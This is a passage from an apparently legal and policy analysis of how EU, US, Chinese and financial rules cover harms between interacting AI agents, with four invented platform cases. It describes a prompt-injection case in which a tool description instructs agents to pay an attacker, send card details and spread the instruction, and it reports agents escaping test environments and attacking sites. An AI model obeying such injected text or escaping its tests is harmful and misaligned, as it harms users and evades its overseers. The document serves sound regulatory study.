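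A supervisor for the whole ecosystem would look for patterns that no single duty-holder can see. For example, three platforms might each sound an alarm when 1,000 of their agents switch energy supplier within an hour. If 600 agents switch on each platform in the same hour, no alarm sounds, even though 1,800 have switched in total. A supervisor that received hourly totals from all three platforms would notice the pattern. It would then need the power to order a remedy, perhaps by telling the developer of a shared model to stagger the agents' decisions.

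Deciding when to intervene would be difficult. The 1,800 agents might have found a better price, and an order to slow them down would cost their owners money. Financial regulators had decades of price records to help them set thresholds for trading halts, but nobody has comparable records for agents. A supervisor should probably begin by collecting statistics and running simulations, and have emergency powers only for clear cases such as a spreading attack. China's Opinions take a first step by proposing indicators for monitoring the intelligent internet, but they don't create a supervisor with such powers.

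### Orchestration or shared infrastructure

Scholars disagree about where in the ecosystem a law should place most of its duties. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) favours the *orchestration layer*, the software that coordinates several agents. This software divides a large task into parts, chooses an agent for each part, carries information between the agents and resolves conflicts between them. It may also have one agent review another's work, request human approval and restart a task when agents get stuck in a loop.

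Hacker and Holweg argue that interactions between agents create new risks of misalignment, which oversight limited to each agent's model misses. They would regulate agents as AI systems with distinct obligations under the AI Act. They also expect these interactions to matter more over time, because small, specialised agents are cheaper to build and test, and companies can reuse them.

This is a good case for making the company that runs the orchestration software responsible. In the travel example, one company could have checked what its chatbot told the booking agent and added a checkpoint before the purchase. The checkpoint would be similar to the "traffic light" system Hacker and Holweg propose, in which riskier tasks need more authorisation. However, no one orchestrates 2,000 pricing agents owned by 2,000 shops. The proposal works best in the tier with a single organisation, where somebody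 can already act.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, argues that society needs shared technical systems and protocols outside the agents themselves, much as online shopping needed secure connections between browsers and websites. These systems would attribute actions to agents and the people behind them, for example through identity credentials. They would also shape how agents interact, for example by letting them make binding commitments, and help detect and remedy harm, for example by undoing an agent's actions. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* draws on the law on human agents to argue for similar measures. It warns that monitoring and penalties may not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret, so new technical and legal infrastructure is needed to support visibility and liability.

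Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that computer science can solve many of the problems lawyers worry about, because ordinary software architecture already limits what an agent can do. For instance, an agent that sends every request to a company's server depends on that company's permission. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Desai and Riedl consider these constraints arguably stronger than the legal discipline that applies to human agents.

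Their point is persuasive for a hosted agent that tries to empty its user's bank account. It is less persuasive for an agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's laptop, and it doesn't address harms that occur even when every server correctly approves every request. For those, the infrastructure argument is stronger. But infrastructure mostly makes it possible to act. For example, an identity system can show that 100 reviewers have one owner, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

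### Vagueness, surveillance, cost and evasion

A duty to "prevent harm to the agent ecosystem" would be too vague to enforce. A shop owner could not know whether a price cut affected 10,000 other agents. The duties would have to concern things the people bound by them can observe, such as whether they checked a credential, kept a log for six months or reported an attack within 72 hours. Only the supervisor should have to assess the ecosystem. This would make the law workable, but a company could meet every duty while a harm that none of them covered continued.

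Surveillance is a more serious problem, because a central record of agents' contacts would reveal a great deal about their owners. Anyone who saw that an agent had contacted a divorce lawyer, a cancer clinic and a lender in the same week could draw conclusions about its owner without reading the messages. With 10,000 agents making 100 contacts each per day, the invented platform alone would add a million entries to the record daily.

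Good design can reduce this risk. A registry can digitally sign an agent's credential, so that other agents can check the signature without telling the registry whom they are dealing with. They only need to download a list of suspended agents from time to time. Platforms could keep detailed logs but send only totals to the supervisor, which could see individual records only for a specific investigation. A government that wants to monitor its citizens could still order a registry to do more, and a mandatory identity for every agent would make that easier.

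The time spent on registration depends on what the law requires people to register. If each registration takes half an hour, registering the 3,000 owners on the hypothetical platform takes 1,500 hours, while registering all 10,000 agents separately takes 5,000. Updates could eventually take more time than the initial registration. If a new version of one model required new capability descriptions for 3,300 agents, at ten minutes each, every such update would add 550 hours. Registering owners once and letting software update the agents' entries would take much less time and do more to counter fake identities.

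The agents a supervisor most wants to see are the least likely to register. Criminals have no reason to apply, and agents that escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did, won't present valid credentials. Even lawful owners can avoid a registry by letting an agent operate their web browser, which makes the agent look like a person to the platform. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill assumes agents will connect through a separate interface and doesn't address those that use a browser this way.

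Registration can still be useful if unregistered agents have fewer privileges. A platform might let them read but not post, or limit their payments to €20 a day. An honest owner would then have a reason to register their agent, and an attacker would have to steal a valid identity or work within the limits. The effectiveness of these limits depends largely on how well platforms can recognise an agent that imitates a person. The limits also have to apply across many platforms, because an agent restricted on one can move to another. National registries will have the same problem if China's identity codes are incompatible with whatever standard emerges in the United States, because a registrar in one country could not suspend an agent in the other.

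## Liability, consumer and competition law: rules that attach to conduct

Contract, negligence, consumer protection and competition law apply to what people and companies do, or to the damage they cause. A judge can apply these laws without knowing how much computing power went into a model or how many users a platform has. Someone cheated by an unregistered agent, for example, may still be able to sue its owner.

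Some people therefore argue that AI law needs no regulated unit of its own. Their argument depends on three premises: that a responsible person is behind every harmful agent, that the victim can prove fault and causation, and that the prospect of having to pay damages makes people careful. If all three are true, lawmakers don't need thresholds or lists of uses, and owners of harmless agents have no forms to fill in.

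### The company behind the agent

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), defended much of this argument at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson wants to enforce existing law and consider new powers only if product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," Ferguson said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He objected to describing agents as if they were people because companies could use such language to avoid blame.

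These remarks are not a formal rule, but the FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, reportedly in part over agents that operated outside their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied.

Ferguson has been more lenient towards toolmakers. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the agency cancelled the order in 2025. His position is therefore clearer for a company that uses an agent in its own business than for the developer of a general agent that a customer misuses.

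British regulators also start from existing law. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

On October 30, 2026, the authority and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents and describes the work the four regulators have under way. On November 16, they sent ministers a DRCF letter setting out what they expect of firms that sell such agents. The employee comparison fits personal agents less well, because a consumer who sends an agent shopping is not running a business, and consumer law mostly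 gives that person rights rather than duties.

American courts may also hold a supplier responsible. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), summarising an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes a case against Workday, a maker of recruitment software. The court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. A contract that assigns all liability to the employer would not bind the job applicants.

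CPI notes that under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, people and companies that built, altered or used an AI system can't defend themselves by blaming the system. But defendants can still dispute causation or blame one another. If a harm involves two agents and a shared tool, the agents' owners, the developers and the toolmaker could all do so.

Some laws also require intent. The main US hacking statute, for example, covers a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that such laws are poorly suited to agents. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, a prosecutor may find that no person had the necessary intent. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

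The first premise is therefore fairly sound for an established company that deploys its own agent, but much weaker when an owner is anonymous or many parties each contributed a little.

### When two agents make a deal

Agency law determines when one person, the agent, can bind another, the principal. A legal agent is a person who can owe duties and be sued, and courts generally treat software as its user's tool. So although DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* describes agentic AI as acting on behalf of users, such software is generally not an agent in the legal sense.

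Two such tools can still make a binding contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. If one agent offers a used bicycle for $380 and another accepts, the contract is normally between their owners.

Suppose the buyer had told the agent to spend no more than $300. If the agent were human, the court would ask whether the buyer's conduct had led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent had authority to pay more. A buyer who gave the agent an unrestricted payment card would probably lose that argument and have to pay the extra $80, but could perhaps claim it from the agent's developer.

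The case is harder if the buyer's agent mentioned the $300 limit in a message that only the seller's agent read. The law usually treats a principal as knowing what a human agent learns on the job, but it is less clear whether a seller "knows" what its software has read.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault cut off a cryptocurrency exchange's price data, its software automatically bought ether for customers from a trading program. The program sold at a preset price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on an obvious mistake. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no intention to exploit such a mistake, and ruled against the exchange.

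The majority confined this reasoning to programs that always produce the same output from the same input. An agent built on a language model may negotiate a price that no programmer ever considered, so a court would learn little about the deal from what the programmer knew. A court could look instead at what the owner knew when giving the instruction, or treat the owner as knowing what was in the messages the agent received. The second rule would give owners a reason to monitor their agents, but it could hold them to facts that are hard to find among thousands of messages.

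An agent may need a platform's permission as well as its user's. In March 2026 a US federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from users' Amazon accounts because the users had authorised it but Amazon had not. The case went to an appeals court. According to CPI, if the ruling stands, platforms will have broad power to block outside agents, even those their customers want to use.

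### Fault in Chinese courts

China has no general AI statute, so its judges also rely on existing law. In an opinion on AI disputes published on September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court told them to require fault for liability unless a statute provides otherwise. To decide fault, judges should consider factors such as the AI's autonomy and transparency, the precautions that were technically possible, and how well the AI's user could foresee and control the damage.

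The court treats physical products differently from software that generates content. Sun Haoliang (2026), a law professor writing in Legal Daily, explains that a self-driving car can directly injure people or damage property, so product liability applies. The victim must prove a defect but not the manufacturer's fault. Generative AI mainly produces information. If its output defames someone, the provider becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim sends a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity.

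An agent does not fit neatly into either group because it is software that can delete files or spend money. A notice can stop a chatbot from repeating a false accusation, but a payment that takes two seconds is complete before anyone can send a notice. The general fault rule would presumably apply to that payment.

Fault can be hard to establish even against a single provider. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes a December 2025 ruling in which a Hangzhou court cleared a chatbot's operator of liability for a false answer. The operator had used common industry techniques to improve accuracy and had warned users about errors. People's Court Daily mentions another case, in which the provider was liable after its AI invented a criminal charge. If every developer on the hypothetical platform took the usual precautions, a court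 could conclude that nobody was at fault for harm that arose from interactions between their agents.

The opinion does more to help victims obtain evidence. After a road accident, a court can order the car's maker, seller or operator to hand over complete records from the driving system, National Business Daily reports. An AI developer that denies copyright infringement must produce evidence about its training data and how its model works, according to China Youth Daily. A similar rule for agent logs would help establish what happened, but it would not make careful conduct negligent.

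Chinese law also has a rule for dividing damages. CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) quotes Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University on accidents that combine a defect in a driver-assistance car with the driver's error. Each party pays according to its responsibility, or an equal share if the shares can't be determined. Under the equal-share rule, the owners of three agents would each pay ¥3,000 of a ¥9,000 loss, but the victim would first have to show that all three were liable.

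People's Court Daily reports that judges may find someone not liable for infringement if they provide open-source code free of charge and openly explain its functions and security risks.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union, by contrast, counts software as a product under its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. Manufacturers are liable for damage caused by defects in their products even if they were careful. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

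The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products, but a substantial software update can bring an older agent under the new rules. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, and it is unclear how many of the 27 will do so on time. In a state that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private manufacturer, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

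Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

1. If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
2. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
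3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove it.

The directive also covers some interactions between products, because a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products likely to be used with the one at issue. For example, a ventilation agent opens a window whenever the air is humid, and another company's heating agent turns off the boiler whenever a window is open. During a cold week while the owner is away, a pipe freezes and causes €8,000 in damage. Both agents worked as designed, but a court could still find that the heating agent should have kept the house above freezing. If both manufacturers are liable, the owner can claim the full €8,000 from either one, and the manufacturers can then settle their shares.

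The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of a customer who overpays because two pricing agents keep prices high, or a shop whose agent makes a bad deal. The European Commission proposed another directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. National law therefore governs most of these claims.

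Even a rule about damage has to define the unit it covers, which here means deciding what counts as a product. Free software that volunteers develop outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Microsoft could therefore be liable for a fault that its product Scout inherited from OpenClaw, while the volunteers who wrote the code would not be.

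### Whether paying afterwards deters enough

Liability encourages precautions best when the person who could take them can also afford to pay for the damage. A large company may have to compensate every victim in full, and its insurer may insist on safeguards. But if a hobbyist with €5,000 in assets runs an agent with a 5% chance of causing a €200,000 loss, the expected damage is €10,000, while the hobbyist's expected payment is at most €250. A €1,000 safeguard that removes the risk is worthwhile for society, but the hobbyist saves money by going without it.

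Compulsory insurance could correct this, as it does for cars. But insurers would need records of past losses to set a sensible premium, and companies seldom publish their agents' failures.

Small losses spread over many people cause the opposite problem. A customer who overpays €1 a week loses €52 a year, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. In the earlier example of 2,000 pricing agents, each shop gains €18,250 a year. An authority that catches one shop in ten would have to take at least €182,500 from each shop it catches to make the practice unprofitable on average. Collective lawsuits and large fines can help only if the shops have broken the law.

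### High prices without an agreement

Competition law may not apply to those shops. EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a term that includes looser forms of coordination, while the main US rule requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Both laws allow a shop to watch its rival's prices and independently decide to match them. When this keeps prices high without an agreement, economists call it *tacit collusion*.

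The law has a good reason to allow it, since a judge could hardly order a shop to ignore its competitors when setting prices. The rule also mattered less when people changed prices by hand. In the earlier example, a shop that cut its price from €10 to €9 earned an extra €100 before its rival responded the next day. If sales are spread evenly around the clock and the rival's agent responds in ten minutes, the extra profit is about €0.69, followed by the same loss of €50 a day. The agent therefore has almost nothing to gain from cutting its price.

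The law is much clearer when people agree on prices and use software to carry out the plan. A seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to this in the United States in 2015. If two shops' agents promised each other by message to keep charging €10, a European authority could probably treat the exchange as a concerted practice. It would then have to attribute the messages to the shops. EU law holds a company responsible for its employees' cartel contacts even if managers knew nothing about them. A company is generally responsible for an independent contractor's contacts only if it directed the conduct, knew about it, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. The employee rule would be much stricter for agents' owners, and nobody has settled which rule applies to agents.

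Shared software is another difficult case. In *Eturas* (2016), a booking system had told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts, and the EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had independently licensed the same pricing software. California now bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and also bans coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. Neither ban would clearly cover two shops that separately chose agents running on the same model.

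Competition authorities also often depend on insiders to report cartels. Britain's authority offers up to £250,000 for information about a cartel, but if two pricing agents collude, their owners may not know about it.

Market investigations are a more promising tool, and in effect they regulate a market as a whole. The British competition authority can examine a market and impose remedies if the market's features harm competition, even if no company has broken the law. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023.

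An authority could, for instance, limit how often agents may raise prices but let them cut prices at any time. Austria has long had such a rule for petrol stations. A shop could win customers with a price cut but could not quickly return to the old price once its rival had matched it. The effect is uncertain, because an agent that anticipates this may be even less willing to cut prices. The authority would need to test the remedy in the market concerned, and a British investigation can take 18 months before any remedy begins.

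## Four agent-to-agent harms tested against each regime

A market investigation can deal with high prices that companies didn't agree on, but many harms between agents don't involve prices. Four cases on the invented platform show how much existing law covers.

The assumptions favour the laws. All three models exceed the EU and US compute thresholds, and each developer has more than $500 million in revenue. The operator is a small company with 40 staff and €8 million in turnover. None of the 50 agent types has a purpose on the EU's high-risk list. The test of each legal system assumes that the operator, the owners and their customers are all in its jurisdiction.

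**High prices.** Two thousand agents set prices for shops. They keep charging €10 instead of €9 without any agreement, so customers overpay by €36.5 million a year.

**A hostile tool**
An attacker edits a currency converter's description in the shared registry to instruct any agent that reads it to pay the attacker €20, send its owner's card details and repeat the instructions in its next message. By evening 900 agents have obeyed, including some that never used the converter, and the attacker has €18,000.

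**An overloaded website.** After an update to one model, all 3,300 agents that run on it check the same electricity supplier's prices at 8 a.m. Each sends 20 requests a minute, so together they send 1,100 a second. The supplier's website can handle only 200, and it fails for six hours.

**Fake reviews.** The owner of a badly rated shop registers 96 extra agents, which post favourable reviews. The shop's complaint rate falls from 25% to 1%, and buyers' agents send it 200 customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

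### When the EU requires a report

The AI Act requires reports only of *serious incidents*. These are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

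Providers of high-risk systems report an incident to the national authority of the country where it happened. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), they have 15 days after becoming aware of it, ten if someone has died, and two if it disrupts critical infrastructure or is also a widespread infringement across several countries. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists August 2, 2026 as the duty's start date. The duty probably has little effect yet, because legislators have postponed the main high-risk rules. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* invited comments on the draft until November 7, 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version.

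Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so the Code of Practice explains how the duty works for models. Its deadlines range from two to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

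Most of the four cases don't meet the definition. Under the draft guidance, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and a customer who overpays €1 has no damaged property. The electricity supplier's website works again after six hours, so the disruption is not irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include patient records that nobody can restore and a substation that takes years to replace.

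What the pricing agents did may not even count as an "incident", because the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and these agents did what their owners wanted.

### Why causation is hard to show

Under the draft guidance, an AI system causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This test works well for the draft's examples, which each involve a single AI system, such as one that misreads a medical image and misleads a doctor.

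It gives odd results for the overloaded website. If any one agent had been absent, the site would still have received almost 1,100 requests a second. If the largest agent type has 300 of the agents, the site would still have received 1,000 a second without that type. So no single agent or agent type caused the failure, but the model did, because all the requests came from agents that run on it. Whether anyone has a causal incident to report therefore depends on which unit the law regulates.

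High prices create the opposite problem. When two shops compete, either agent could bring the price down by undercutting the other, so both cause the high price, even though neither has malfunctioned.

Even complete records may not show who was responsible. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best automated method identified the agent that caused a task to fail in 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the records and marked 15% to 30% of the cases as uncertain. Newer models may do better, but an investigator on an open platform would have less complete records, because each owner and developer holds only some of them.

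Incident reports would also be split among authorities. Model developers report to the AI Office and providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and each describes only what its own logs show. Nugteren concludes that no authority would receive a complete account. In some cases nobody would report at all, because the deadline starts only when a provider becomes aware of an incident.

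*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft assumes an incident involves one system and one event. It mentions a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split the work into tasks that each looked harmless to Anthropic's model Claude. It also objects that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report what they see.

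The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, so that last objection is slightly too strong. But the owners and developers of the pricing agents may not have breached the Act, in which case there would be no grounds for a complaint.

### What OpenAI reported

Developers have considerable discretion over what they report. OpenAI notified the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not file a formal report about RubyGems, a public software registry that its agents targeted in May. The independent security researchers who revealed the incident said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account.

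Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported an incident in which thousands of its agents allegedly took over a German website. Euractiv says it did not. But The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had received an incident report from the company. The spokesperson may have been referring to the report about Hugging Face.

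Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

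Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to the tests from which the agents escaped. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the view that the Act's research exemption covers testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports another view, from people familiar with the matter, that the companies may have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. It also reports that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The dispute does not affect the four cases, because all the agents on the invented platform are already in use.

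### Reporting in the US, China and finance

In July 2025, only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since joined them. Under SB 53, a frontier developer normally has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers four kinds:

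- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

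None of the four cases qualifies as a critical safety incident under California's law. Nobody is hurt, no single incident comes near $1 billion in damage, and no model deceives its developer. New York's law will require reports within 72 hours, and Illinois uses similar definitions, but neither would change the result. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, which would help if an outsider noticed one first.

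Chinese and financial-sector rules often apply based on the damage to the victim's systems. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report security incidents above certain levels of data loss, financial damage or disruption, generally within four hours. EU financial firms must report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), whether or not AI was involved.

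This approach avoids much of the causation problem because a company can report its own outage without knowing whose agents caused it. But the report may reveal little about the agents.

### The results

In the test of financial regulation, the agents trade shares for licensed firms on an EU exchange. The high prices become a wide gap between the prices at which market makers buy and sell. The hostile tool becomes a shared data service, the overloaded website becomes an exchange where 3,300 agents sell at once, and the fake reviews become trades that one owner makes with itself to imitate demand.

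An asterisk marks an answer that lawyers dispute or that the law leaves unsettled. The third column lists only parties whose duties relate to the harm in question.

| Case and regime | Covered unit | Duty-holder | Must examine interaction? | Must anyone report? | Who could order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High prices, EU | Models, agents, platform | Model developers* | Unclear* | No | Some national competition authorities |
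| High prices, US | Models | No | No | No | FTC* |
| High prices, China | Public AI services | No | No | No | No |
| High prices, finance | Algorithms, firms, exchange | Market makers, exchange | No | No | Exchange |
| Hostile tool, EU | Models, agents, platform, commercial tools | Toolmaker*, model developers* | Unclear* | Partly* | Courts and national authorities |
| Hostile tool, US | Models, businesses holding data | Businesses holding data | No | For leaked data | Courts |
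| Hostile tool, China | AI services, networks | Network operators | No | Above a threshold | Cyberspace authorities |
| Hostile tool, finance | Firms, their IT suppliers | Firms | Partly | If major | Firms, exchange, supervisor |
| Overloaded website, EU | Models, agents, platform | Model developer* | Unclear* | Electricity supplier, if severe | AI Office |
| Overloaded website, US | Models | No | No | No | Courts* |
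| Overloaded website, China | AI services, networks | Electricity supplier | No | Supplier, above a threshold | Cyberspace authorities |
| Overloaded website, finance | Algorithms, firms, exchange | Firms, exchange | Yes | Exchange | Exchange, supervisor |
| Fake reviews, EU | Seller, platform | Seller, operator | No | No | Consumer authorities* |
| Fake reviews, US | Seller | Seller | No | No | FTC* |
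| Fake reviews, China | Seller, platform | Seller, operator | Partly | Unclear* | Market regulator |
| Fake reviews, finance | Traders, brokers, exchange | Traders, brokers, exchange | Yes | Brokers, exchange | Exchange, supervisor |

### High prices

In the EU, a model developer can conclude under the Code of Practice that high shop prices are not a systemic risk and do nothing further. Without an agreement, only an authority with market investigation powers, such as Germany's, could act.

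The US answers are "no" because the state AI laws deal only with catastrophic risk, and no other law makes anyone study or report prices that shops set independently. The FTC can prohibit "unfair methods of competition" even without an agreement, but lawyers disagree about how far this power extends. In *Ethyl* (1984), an appeals court set aside an FTC order against pricing practices that makers of petrol additives had adopted independently, because the FTC had not shown that the companies had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked a legitimate business reason.

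China's 2023 measures mainly concern content, and its competition law generally applies only when companies coordinate or one is dominant. Its policy on agents imposes no binding duties. Governments can cap profit margins when the prices of important goods rise sharply, but the prices in this case have only failed to fall.

In finance, an exchange can limit the gap between the buying and selling prices quoted by market makers that have agreed to quote there, without having to prove collusion. But no firm has to examine whether its algorithm and its rivals' algorithms together keep the gap wide, and no one has to report a wide gap that is within the limit.

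### A hostile tool

If the currency converter is a commercial product, its maker may have to report the attack under the Cyber Resilience Act, although it is doubtful whether the Act covers a description in plain English. A business that controls leaked personal data must normally notify the EU's data protection authorities within 72 hours, but someone using an agent for purely personal purposes has no such duty.

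Model developers' obligations are also uncertain. Gardhouse points out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code acknowledges risks from interaction but doesn't explain what developers must do about them, or whether they are responsible at all.

In the US, businesses must protect data and notify people whose card details leak, but these duties do not require anyone to trace how a hostile text passes from agent to agent. The damage is also far too small for the frontier laws to apply. China requires network operators to keep their systems secure, but its standard on agent interaction is still a draft, so the answer to the third question is "no".

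DORA makes financial firms assess their dependence on outside technology suppliers. This assessment covers a shared data service but not how other firms' agents respond to it.

### An overloaded website

Hacker and colleagues would treat this kind of failure as a possible systemic risk, because one widely used model can make hundreds of applications fail together. Under the AI Act's narrower definition, it is unclear whether the developer has to examine the risk, because the developer could argue that a much weaker model might also send too many requests.

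The electricity supplier may have to report the outage under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. It would have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, but only if the disruption to its services was severe.

No US AI law covers a six-hour website failure, which explains the three "no" answers. A court might still order a stop. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge barred a company from searching eBay's site with automated software, partly because others might follow and together overload the site. To get a similar order, the supplier would have to sue thousands of owners or persuade a judge that the model's developer was responsible.

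In China, the supplier must protect its own network, but no binding rule requires the model's developer to examine how thousands of agents behave together. An exchange, by contrast, must test its capacity, halt disorderly trading and inform its regulator.

### Fake reviews

Consumer law in the EU and the US bans fake reviews. But the law protects consumers, and here only agents read the reviews, so it is unsettled whether the shop owner broke it. A court would probably apply the ban, because the reviews changed where consumers spent their money.

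EU law also requires the operator to state whether and how it checks that reviewers have used the product. The operator could meet this duty by saying that it doesn't check. Only very large platforms have to look for inauthentic use. Neither EU nor US law requires the operator to report fake reviews.

A Chinese operator must verify its users' identities, so it could see that one person owns all 97 agents. It must also report prohibited information it discovers, although it is unclear whether this includes a fake review. Exchanges and brokers have the clearest duties, because they must look for manipulative trades and report suspicious ones.

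### Where the gaps come from

One way to find the cause of a gap is to change a single fact and see whether the gap closes.

If the EU's top tier for platforms began at 3,000 users instead of 45 million, the operator would have to assess inauthentic use, which would help with the fake reviews. A lower threshold for training compute would not change any of the four cases, because all three models already exceed the current one. It would matter on a platform that ran on smaller models.

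The severity thresholds matter more. Without the word "irreversible", the overloaded website might count as a serious incident, though somebody would still have to show which system caused it. In the US, lowering the $1 billion figure would not cover the high prices, because they are not a single incident.

Missing information is the main problem where the law already bans the conduct. Consumer authorities can act against the shop owner once they know that 97 agents have the same owner, but outside China and finance, no one is required to find out. The hostile tool poses a similar problem, since each affected owner sees only one strange payment.

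Weak enforcement worsens the harm from the hostile tool. Under the AI Act, a national authority has seven days to act after a provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident, but the instruction reached 900 agents in one day. Even a well-staffed authority could not have stopped it in time without the operator's help.

The unit each regime regulates explains most of the remaining gaps. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around separate models or systems will probably fail to address risks that arise when agents operate in real settings. The overloaded website fits this criticism because each of the 3,300 agents looks ordinary on its own, and the problem is visible only when they are counted together. Financial regulation does better in this case because it also covers the exchange, which monitors activity across all participants.

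Changing the unit that the law regulates would only partly solve the problem of high prices. A supervisor with every shop's records would see the pattern immediately, but it would also need power over the market as a whole to act if each shop's conduct was legal.

### Whether existing duties already cover interaction

A defender of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't need to name the agent ecosystem. Providers of high-risk systems must identify reasonably foreseeable risks, make their systems resilient to errors from interacting with other systems, and, where relevant, analyse interactions with other AI systems after release. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess those risks and, under the Code, should consider interaction. Testing an agent alone is therefore not enough if contact with other agents is foreseeable.

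Contact between agents is foreseeable on this platform. Nugteren argues that providers will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as more agents from different companies work together through shared protocols. The brief also cites an experiment in which two models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when used together, compared with under 3% when each worked separately. The researchers combined the models to show how someone could misuse them, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that meet by chance. But a provider that knows about the result can hardly assume that models that are safe separately will also be safe together.

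Critics answer that no provider can test every possible partner. The 50 agent types on the platform form 1,225 pairs, and at eight hours per pair, testing them all would take 9,800 hours. Nugteren instead proposes testing each type in a few typical situations, such as competition or conflicting instructions. With four situations of eight hours each, testing all 50 types would take 1,600 hours, divided among their developers. This is a reasonable reading of a duty to consider foreseeable risks, because the law does not require providers to anticipate every encounter.

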